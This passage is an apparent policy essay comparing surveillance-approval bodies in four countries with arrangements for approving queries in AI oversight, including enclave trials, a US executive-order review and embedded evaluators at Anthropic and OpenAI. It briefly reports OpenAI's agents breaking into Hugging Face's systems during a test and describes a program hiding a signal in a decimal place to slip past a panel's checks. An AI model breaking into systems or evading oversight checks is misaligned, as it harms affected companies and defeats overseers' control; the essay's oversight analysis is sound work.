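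The office still depends on the government for documents and money. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024. The Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, sets the budget of the office that reviews them, and cut it by about 4 per cent for 2025/26.

### The Dutch board and its refusals

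The Netherlands has a three-member board, the TIB, made up of two people with judicial experience and one technical expert. When one of the two intelligence services wants to hack a computer or tap a line, the responsible minister must first give permission, which the board then reviews. It checks whether the measure is necessary and as targeted as possible, whether the harm is proportionate to the aim, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the service may not go ahead.

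The board's workload is growing. It handled 4,445 requests in 2024, over 30 per cent more than in 2023 (TIB, 2025). It found 159 of them (3.6 per cent) unlawful, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*. In 2025 the board found 206 of 4,615 requests (4.5 per cent) unlawful. The services revised and resubmitted nearly 70 per cent of these, and the board then approved them. The remaining 60 made up 1.3 per cent of all requests. The American court's rate of outright denials that year was 1.2 per cent.

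The increase in the refusal rate from 3.6 to 4.5 per cent doesn't prove that the board became stricter. The board blamed carelessness, such as missing information, for over 25 per cent of the refusals at the civilian service and about 15 per cent at the military one, and linked part of this to the civilian service's decision to do less internal legal checking. If carelessness caused a fifth of the 206 refusals, the other 165 would be 3.6 per cent of requests, the same as the total refusal rate for 2024. Some refusals in 2024 were presumably due to carelessness too, so the rate of refusals for other reasons may have risen slightly.

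Many of the other refusals concerned people the services did not suspect of anything. For example, if the cousin in Lisbon were a Dutch target, the service might want to hack the woman's phone because he writes to her. The board sometimes allows this but requires a stronger justification, and it wrote that the services wanted to do it far more often than the law permits. It also refused some operations meant to gain access to large amounts of data for future use.

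The technical member's expertise may matter most when a request leaves something out. In 2025 the military service asked to use its hacking power without describing the specific technical risks. The board already knew of risks the service could have described, and it found the permission unlawful. American judges missed this kind of omission in the Carter Page applications, although a board is more likely to know about the risks of a hacking technique than about one suspect's past.

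The board has criticised Dutch interception of internet cables but has not stopped it, and the practice expanded in 2025, with more access points and larger teams. The board's report for that year found that the volume of data collected still seemed out of proportion to the useful information obtained. It said the board considers this when the services ask for renewals. The surveillance court, by contrast, renewed the phone-record programme for years on the government's word that it was vital.

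### The law that followed the agencies' complaints

The Dutch services had complained for years that the approval rules were too slow and rigid for investigating hackers working for states such as Russia and China. These hackers can switch servers before a service gets permission to follow them. The government responded with a Temporary Act, in force since 1 July 2024, that removed the need for the board's prior approval of some powers. In some of these cases another watchdog, the CTIVD, now makes binding decisions during or after the operation. Bert Hubert, then the board's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

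The Act also dropped the requirement that the services justify each cable channel separately when exploring which ones are worth intercepting. In 2025 they explored more data streams, and more kinds of them, than before. This is some evidence that the old rule, which the board enforced, had restrained them, because the country and the services stayed the same while the rule changed. But the services were also putting more effort into cable interception, which would have increased the numbers anyway.

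Ministers gained a right to appeal to the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, and won the first case in May 2025. The Council found that the board had misunderstood how broad the minister's permission was and how the service would reduce the data, and ordered it to decide again. Appeals can therefore correct the board's factual mistakes. But as in the United States, people under surveillance cannot appeal.

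The board now has to write out every element of a refusal because the decision may be appealed, and this takes up much of its 17 staff's time. In one case, a service applied under the Temporary Act to renew an operation that had run for years, and the board foresaw that it would have to refuse. To avoid interrupting the operation during an appeal, the board suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law. It approved that request at once and refused the other. The board applied the law both times, but it also helped the applicant find a request that would succeed, much as the American court's staff do when they phone about a draft.

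The services used the Temporary Act for only 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5 per cent of the total, so most of the board's work has not changed. In urgent cases under the ordinary law, they can start on the minister's oral permission and ask for the board's approval afterwards. The board found in 2025 that the services had wrongly claimed urgency four times, but it attached no consequences to these findings.

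### A privacy representative in Sweden

Sweden set up a Foreign Intelligence Court in 2009 to approve requests from the National Defence Radio Establishment, which intercepts communications crossing the country's borders. A request must identify the cables or other channels the agency wants to search, and the search terms, or at least the categories of terms, it will use. A permit lasts up to six months. The agency may use terms tied to a particular person, such as a phone number, only if doing so is exceptionally important.

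In Sweden, a privacy representative normally attends the hearings. The government appoints these representatives, who are judges, former judges or practising lawyers. The representative can read the whole file and speak, but the court may proceed without one if waiting would seriously harm the operation. In the United States, by contrast, the judge chooses whether to appoint an outside lawyer. Like the American amici, the Swedish representative has no client to question.

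Outsiders cannot tell whether this makes the Swedish court less deferential, because they cannot see how often representatives object or whether the judges listen to them. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Swedish court had never held a public hearing by 2021, and all its decisions were confidential. The Swedish design looks fairer than the American one, but the American court publishes far more about what it does.

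### What the European court required in 2021

On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British and Swedish systems for intercepting communications in bulk. Campaigners had brought both cases under the right to respect for private life. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* the judges accepted that a country may intercept in bulk, but required safeguards from the collection of the data to its final use. A body independent of the executive must approve the interception at the outset. The judges called court approval an important safeguard but did not require it.

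They also considered who should approve the selectors. Agencies use so many, and change them so often, that listing them all for approval might be impractical. But the selectors determine whose messages an analyst can read, so the approval must at least identify their types or categories. If a selector belongs to an identifiable person, the agency must record why using it is necessary and proportionate, and someone inside the agency must separately check that reasoning before the selector is used.

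If GCHQ wants to search bulk data for 202-555-0143, this ruling requires the independent body to know that GCHQ will search by phone number, and a second GCHQ official to approve this particular number. No judge has to see the number. The surveillance court's yearly approval of Section 702 works similarly. The European minimum is therefore much weaker than the warrant that American critics want.

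The court set a higher standard for journalists. A judge or another independent body must approve selectors that the agency knows are connected to a journalist, or that are highly likely to bring up confidential journalistic material. IPCO now lists prior approval of such searches among the commissioners' duties. The commissioners already decided similar requests for call records. In one 2024 case, someone phoned a regional newspaper to report two explosive devices, and investigators requested records of the newspaper's incoming calls for one hour. The commissioner treated every caller in that hour as a possible source and still approved the request.

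Britain lost because its older law, which Parliament had already replaced, let a minister approve bulk interception alone. The law also did not require applications to list the categories of selectors, or require internal approval for selectors linked to individuals. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the judges accepted the Swedish court's prior approval but found that Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require officials to consider privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners, and gave people no effective review afterwards. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who wrote separately in the British case, thought the new minimum standards were far too weak.

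### The four bodies compared

| Body | Who is heard | Technical expertise | Binding? | Published refusals | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American surveillance court | The government, sometimes an outside lawyer or expert | Outside experts, if the judge appoints one | Yes | 3 of 257 in full and 15 in part (2025) | By the government or a company that receives an order |
| British judicial commissioners | The applicant, after a minister or other senior official has approved | An advisory panel | Yes | 13 of about 7,200 (2024) | The issuing authority can ask the head commissioner to reconsider |
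| Dutch TIB | The service, after its minister has approved | One of the three members | Yes | 206 of 4,615, of which 60 remained after revision (2025) | By the minister, since July 2024 |
| Swedish Foreign Intelligence Court | The agency and a privacy representative | No seat reserved for a technical expert | Yes | Rulings are secret | None |

Where the figures are public, the applicant nearly always gets permission in the end. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, for example, approved 13 of 14 ministerial authorisations in 2025 and part of the other, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026). High approval rates are therefore not unique to the American system. But applicants learn what each body will accept, so bodies with equal approval rates could apply very different standards.

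For the same reason, these figures don't show that the Dutch board is about 25 times as strict as the British commissioners. The Dutch services may draft their requests more carelessly or submit more doubtful ones. The board also counts a refusal even if it approves a revised request a week later, while a British commissioner can ask for the revision first and record no refusal. Counting only the Dutch requests that were never approved, even after revision, reduces the ratio to about seven.

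How long an approval lasts also affects the refusal rate. Dutch permissions usually last three months and British interception warrants normally last six, so a year-long operation produces four Dutch requests and two British ones. If both bodies refused one in ten new operations and no renewals, the Dutch rate would be roughly half the British one, even though the two bodies were equally strict. A fair comparison would give all four bodies the same set of applications, including some with important facts removed.

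None of these figures shows whether the approvers received true facts. In July 2026 IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) described "serious and systemic failures" at MI5, which had given false evidence to the High Court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The case concerned an MI5 informant, not a warrant application. MI5 claimed it had never confirmed to a BBC journalist that the man was its informant, but the BBC was its opponent in the High Court, and the journalist had a recording that proved otherwise. A target could sometimes correct a false warrant application in the same way, but all four bodies decide without hearing from the target.

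## Who approves queries in confidential AI oversight today

Unlike a surveillance target, the company being examined in most AI oversight so far knows about the questions and decides which ones an inspector may ask.

Someone has to approve the queries because AI companies and inspectors both hold material they can't show each other. A competitor or foreign spy who obtained a model's weights, the numbers computed in training, could copy the model. Users' conversations with a chatbot can be as private as their email. An inspector who checks whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon needs dangerous test questions, and a company that saw them could train its model to pass.

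Suppose the woman in Washington has asked a chatbot about her medicines, and a researcher wants to know how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Without reading any conversations herself, the researcher can write a program that goes through all of them and returns one number, say 0.4 per cent of answers. But someone could use the same system to count the users with the phone number 202-555-0143 who asked about antidepressants. The answer would be 1 or 0, which would reveal whether the woman had asked about them. Someone therefore has to read each program before it runs.

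Structured transparency means deciding in advance who may learn what, and for what purpose, then using rules and technology to keep everything else hidden. In the example, the researcher learns how common dangerous doses are, the company learns what she asked, and the conversations stay where they are. Software can enforce these terms, but people must decide who sets them.

### Two trials with hidden data

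*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software that the nonprofit OpenMined has built for such queries. A researcher sends a program to the company that owns the data. Someone at the company reads the program and approves or rejects it. If it is approved, it runs on the real data and the researcher receives only the answer.

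The French video site Dailymotion tried this in 2023 through the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, internet companies and civil-society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Dailymotion put a dataset on a secure server. The dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the site's algorithm had recommended it. The company also gave the researchers mock data so they could write and test their code without seeing the real records.

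The researchers proposed to study whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos, and sent their code with an explanation of how it would test this. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the data, the project did not need an extensive legal review.

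The researchers had to trust that Dailymotion had uploaded complete and accurate records. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions of the system could stop a company from deleting records or substituting a different model for the one under audit. Dailymotion also had final approval of the research question. It could have refused a study of whether its algorithm promoted terrorist propaganda, which would have been closer to the coalition's purpose and more dangerous for the company's reputation.

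In the second trial, which OpenMined described in November 2024, both sides had secrets to protect. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models, supplied biology questions and the code to run them. Anthropic supplied the model. The questions, code and model went into a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs only approved code and can prove which code it ran. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights.

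Either side could block any computation. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the evaluation code both sides had approved. Once the model and the questions were in place, the test took less than two hours.

This design would have blocked a system like the NSA's alert list, because an enclave does not run unapproved code. But the enclave protects only the copy of the data inside it.

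The trial involved no real secrets, however. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset called CAMEL Biology. Neither side had anything to lose, so neither had a reason to refuse. The procedure worked on this small model, but Beers and Toner expect that extending it to the largest ones will take significant engineering. The trial doesn't show whether Anthropic would approve a test that it expected its best model to fail.

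Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's deployments had so far let the owner reject any question. They want legislation for cases in which a company refuses important research. Under one proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and social media companies would have to give the approved ones access to internal information.

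OpenMined is also working on a way for researchers to hide their code from the company. This would make it harder for the company to block embarrassing questions, but also harder for it to notice a program that looked up one woman's medicines. Someone else would have to check for that.

### The government's unpublished review rules

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers AI models with advanced hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access. The period ends when those partners get the model, though some press accounts wrongly count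 the 30 days back from public release.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit, so a developer can legally refuse to take part, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. In June it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market (Forlini 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The shutdown lasted nineteen days (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). De Mooy thinks the companies cooperated because resisting would probably have harmed them more. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its products may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

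Officials wrote the detailed rules in a separate framework and showed it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not intend to publish it. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies largely have to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

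Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing anonymous sources, describes some of the framework's contents. It covers closed models, which outsiders can't download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Several officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. It is unclear who would check the logs, a job Justice Department lawyers do for the FBI's searches.

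The public also learns less about the government's tests than it used to. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Citing two former officials, it added that the government had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that the White House link will bring the centre more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

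### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to tell Axios why it was withholding the framework. Part of the reason may be that the order classifies the hacking tests and requires officials to protect companies' confidential information. If the government published its tests, attackers could learn which abilities it considered most dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass them.

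These are good reasons to hide the tests but weaker reasons to hide the rules. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details must stay classified but sees no danger in publishing the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. De Mooy cites a precedent from export controls, where the government published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

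A developer who hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its model needs review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the government is giving the companies inside the process a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

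De Mooy also wants a written decision, a right of appeal and a default that lets the developer release the model when the time limit expires. The surveillance court lacked some of these safeguards too. But the statute it applied was public even when its rulings were secret, and a company that received an order could challenge it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught this by testing a finished model shortly before release, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs that they are working against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies.

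Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the one-page accord creates no enforceable federal requirements.

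A researcher who uses OpenMined's software gets approval for one program at a time, while an embedded evaluator gets approval for a period of time and a range of material, and can follow up on things that nobody thought to ask about. The company therefore mainly decides what to include in that range and whom the evaluator can talk to.

#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to see this material and report their evidence and conclusions.

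The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, and Anthropic pays it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but it has more to lose than METR if its findings anger Anthropic.

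#### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. The nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, read the models' unedited written reasoning and review selected tests and documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

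Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version and hears disputes. The committee can read findings that the public can't, but it is part of the organisation being examined. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like".

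According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

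This restriction could matter more than the limits on documents. An employee who has noticed a problem can tell an evaluator where to look, but may stay silent if the company will hear about the conversation. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious.

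METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, though the examination will be narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI says it expects to deepen such evaluations, for which no standards yet exist. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI also says evaluators can ask to interview employees who aren't on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. On the published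 terms he is right, because employees don't normally need their employer's permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

Even an evaluator with permission to read everything may lack the time to do so. Two METR researchers and a colleague spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

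### Who can refuse

| Arrangement | Who may ask | Who may refuse | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion trial, 2023 | Outside researchers | Dailymotion | The researchers' finding |
| Enclave trial, 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | Anthropic or the institute | An account of the method |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials | The developer, by not taking part | The order requires nothing |
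| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR | Anthropic, which can limit or end access | METR's risk assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Transluce | OpenAI | A report on released models, with possible redactions, and a list of refused requests |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Apollo | OpenAI, for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Reports and an account of Apollo's limits |

In every row the examined company can say no. A surveillance court judge who turns down the FBI protects someone who isn't there, such as the woman in Washington, but a company that turns down an evaluator may be protecting its users' privacy, its trade secrets or its reputation. An outsider often can't tell which. Transluce's list of refused requests will help, because readers can compare what Transluce asked for with what it got.

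Two bills in Congress would take some of these decisions away from the companies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced one of them, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer says outside evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

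*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

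## Whether bodies approving AI oversight queries would drift toward deference

In the evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company being evaluated decides what to allow. A law or contract could give that decision to an independent body, but that body might come to side with whoever appears before it most often, as critics say the surveillance court has.

The closest published comparisons concern agencies that use AI, not inspectors who check it. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written under the Biden administration, proposes modeling a new AI watchdog on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It warns that agencies often capture or sideline their own civil liberties offices, and that "determined agency lawyers" may interpret AI safeguards away. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, links the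 government's secret readings of surveillance law to AI analysis that independent auditors cannot access. Neither discusses a body that approves queries one at a time, so any prediction about such a body has to be inferred from the court's record.

### Three approving bodies

Suppose there are three panels of three members each. The first decides what a government agency may search for in users' stored conversations with a company's chatbot. The second decides which tests an outside evaluator may run on a laboratory's unreleased model, and the laboratory can ask the panel to refuse a test. The third serves two rival states whose treaty limits the computing power that either may use to train a model. Each state can run programs on the other's data-centre logs if the panel approves them.

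### Who speaks and who supplies the facts

Margulies notes in *Searching for Federal Judicial Power* that the Supreme Court has linked sound judging to the presence of opposing parties who clarify the issues, and the surveillance court usually lacks such parties in its Section 702 work. The first panel would lack them too. If the agency asks for every user who has discussed a certain poison, the panel hears why the agency wants the list, but the users don't know about the request and can't object. The woman in Washington may be on the list because she asked whether a garden plant could kill her dog.

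The chatbot company could object on a user's behalf, as Yahoo did in 2008, but it has its own interests and may not want to fight the government.

The laboratory, by contrast, can send its engineers to every hearing to explain that a test would expose a trade secret, and the evaluator can answer them. The only people absent are those the model might harm. Before the treaty panel, both governments argue their cases with their own scientists present, so there is little risk of a one-sided hearing.

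More of the cases share the surveillance court's reliance on facts that the parties control. The first panel can't check whether the agency's suspicion has any basis, just as the surveillance judges couldn't check the FBI's account of Carter Page. In the second case, the laboratory has the advantage, and it wants the query refused. Only the laboratory knows which models it uses internally and how much of its design a test would reveal, so the panel may have to take its word. Under the treaty, the inspecting state won't reveal the sources behind its suspicion and the host won't reveal what its data centres do, so neither account is complete, though each side has good reason to challenge the other's.

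Just Security proposes a watchdog with access to an AI system's underlying data, its training and testing processes, and the model itself. That access would help a panel check a laboratory's claims if the panel had people who could understand the material. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and listed one as a technologist.

### Blame after a disaster

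Approvers are under pressure to say yes because they may be blamed if they refuse a search and an attack follows, but are seldom blamed for approving too many searches.

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* (2026). OpenAI reported users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged managers to contact the police. The company decided the chats did not meet its threshold and banned the account. In February 2026 the teenager killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge,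 according to the police.

Canada's AI minister then questioned whether voluntary company standards were enough. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI was deciding whether to report a user, not whether to approve a search, but an approving panel would face the same imbalance. If the company had reported a thousand such users, 999 of them harmless, most of the 999 would probably never have found out, and no province would have sued on their behalf. An OpenAI spokeswoman did warn of "unintended consequences from overly broad referrals", but newspapers cannot name the people harmed by them.

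Fear of another attack may have affected Judge Walton's decision in 2009 to let the NSA go on collecting phone records, though nobody can tell from his order how much.

Fear of blame would mostly push the evaluator's panel toward refusing tests rather than approving them. If an approved test leaks part of a model, the laboratory knows at once who allowed it. If the panel refuses a test that would have revealed a danger, the danger stays hidden, and even after an accident outsiders may not learn that anyone proposed the test. Publishing refused requests, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI, would partly correct this bias.

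If the treaty panel refused a query, the inspecting state would accuse it of hiding a violation, and if it approved one, the host would accuse it of helping spies.

### Appeals and walking out

A panel that lets an agency search conversations would repeat the surveillance court's one-way appeals if only the agency could appeal the panel's decisions.

The other two panels have a different weakness, because a party that dislikes a decision can leave. Anthropic can end METR's access, and a state can withdraw from a treaty. A party that can credibly threaten to leave doesn't need an appeal, since the panel must consider whether it would survive an unwelcome ruling. This would favour the laboratory over an evaluator with no comparable threat and, between states, whichever needs the treaty less.

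### From single queries to general rules

A panel can examine queries one by one only while there are few of them. If each of the three members works 1,700 hours a year and spends half an hour on each query, together they can decide about 10,000 a year. An AI agent that rewrites its test after every answer could send that many in a day. The panel would then have to approve types of query, as the surveillance court did with Section 702, and leave individual queries to the people who run them.

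A body approving AI oversight queries could also drift toward deference by routinely signing justifications written by software. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes that danger in intelligence work, where a senior official must approve keeping some intercepted messages beyond the usual five years. Language models can write reasons for keeping messages faster than any human staff, so officials would have far more of them to sign, and each approval might be a weaker check.

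Both the agency and the evaluator would produce this volume of queries. The METR team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in already used AI agents for much of its analysis. Treaty inspectors would more likely run a short list of programs repeatedly. The two states could approve each program once, after months of argument, and their scientists would have time to read it. The general rules would then exist from the start, leaving little room to drift toward them gradually. However, the host could study a fixed list and hide a training run in a place that none of the programs checks.

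### What counts as a query

An approver controls only what the rules define as a query, and the surveillance court has let some automated work fall outside that definition. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, the NSA changed its rules in 2023 so that "processing" no longer counted as a query. Processing included any action that a machine started to identify, label or organise the collected messages, as long as the action did not show them to a person or use them for an investigation.

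The court accepted the change. It reasoned that a query means retrieving something, and that an American's privacy is harmed only when somebody sees or uses the information. It also found that an NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from larger ones does not make queries, because analysts still have to query the smaller datasets. In 2024 it applied the same reasoning to a classified CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive. Analysts must choose to use the tool, and it returns only material related to their search terms.

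The note defends these rulings and proposes a general test of whether the machine makes private information observable to someone. That test is reasonable for the machine's own work but does less to limit the query that comes afterwards. As Just Security explains, a language model matches meaning, not exact words, so an analyst who asks who is organising a protest can get the name of someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". The analyst never has to type the name, which would trigger the rules on searching for Americans.

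In March 2026 the court reportedly took a stricter view of filter tools, which do show an analyst an American's messages. That decision may well be consistent with the ones in which the court was more accepting. But the court made the accepting decisions during its yearly review, and made the stricter one only after agents had used a filter for an unknown number of searches.

Chatbot companies already run software over their users' conversations, such as the abuse detection that flagged the account in British Columbia. If an agency asked the first panel for a list of everyone the software had flagged, the software would already have read every conversation, including the woman's question about her dog. If the panel treated the flagging as processing, it would approve one small query about a list without considering how the list was made. On the Pentagon's use of ChatGPT, *Why bother querying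 FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, by Restore the Fourth, a campaign group against mass surveillance, asks the related question of whether a defendant's lawyer could challenge the chatbot's inferences in court.

An evaluator and a laboratory would dispute how much testing one approval covers. A test can contain 10,000 prompts, and the laboratory could insist on approval for each prompt or for the whole test. Under a treaty, the two states would argue over whether readings from devices such as a sensor that tracks a chip's power use all day need approval. Each state would want to take such readings without approval but would want to approve the other's. Since each state both inspects and is inspected, neither gains much from a one-sided definition of a query.

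### Whom each panel would favour

The table gives a judgement of how strongly each cause would operate, on the reasoning above.

| Cause | Agency searching conversations | Evaluator testing a model | Rival states under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided hearing | Strong | Weak | Absent |
| Facts from one side | Strong, from the agency | Strong, from the laboratory | Each side holds half |
| Blame | Falls on refusals | Falls on approvals that leak | Falls on both |
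| Appeals | Agency only, unless the rules add others | Laboratory can walk out | Either state can walk out |
| Growing volume | Strong | Strong if AI agents write the tests | Weak |
| Disputed definition of a query | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

The first panel would probably come to defer to the agency, since it closely resembles the surveillance court and the court's history is a warning. The second would more likely defer to the laboratory and refuse more queries over time. A critic who looked only for queries approved too easily would miss this drift.

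The laboratory's users lose in both of these cases, sometimes through decisions that appear to protect them. Suppose an evaluator wants to run a program over the conversations to count how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The laboratory objects that its users expect privacy. It may be sincere, and the panel hears a good argument for protecting a user's privacy. That user might care more about whether the chatbot's advice could poison her, but nobody at the hearing is responsible for telling the panel that.

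The treaty panel has no obvious favourite. If it defers to anyone, it will defer to the state that would lose less by leaving the treaty.

### Code can be tested in advance

A panel that approves programs can test them, which a judge reading an FBI application cannot do. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI oversight would repeat the surveillance court's history.

The panel can test each program on invented data before it runs on the real data. Suppose the evaluator's program reports the share of the chatbot's answers that recommend a dangerous dose. The panel's staff invent a million answers, 4,000 of them dangerous, and the program returns 0.4000 per cent. When they remove the one dangerous answer that an invented user received, it returns 0.3999 per cent. Because one person's data hardly changes the result, the result can reveal hardly anything about that person. A program that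 counts the antidepressant questions from the phone number 202-555-0143 returns 1 when the invented woman with that number is in the data and 0 when she is not, so the panel can refuse it without guessing what the applicant intended.

A secure enclave, like the one in the 2024 trial with Anthropic, allows only the approved program to run on the data inside it. If the enclave's log preserves every approved program, a later inspector could repeat the panel's tests and see what the panel let through.

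These advantages depend on the panel understanding the code, and it may not. A program can behave well on invented data and differently on the real data. For example, it might return an average with six decimal places and use the last one to signal whether a particular account exists. Tests would miss this unless the testers happened to invent that account. Many evaluations also use a second AI model to grade the answers of the first. The panel could learn little about what the grader will flag from reading its code, because its behaviour comes from training. Beers and Toner describe a plan to hide researchers' code from the model's owner, which would leave even fewer people able to check it.

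Approving programs one at a time leaves another gap. One query counts the users in Washington who have asked about antidepressants and returns 1,204. A second, a month later, repeats the count without accounts opened in one particular minute in March and returns 1,203. If the woman's account was the only one opened in that minute, the two results together reveal that she asked. Each query looks harmless, and both would pass the test on invented data if the staff ran them separately and allowed for small changes in a count.

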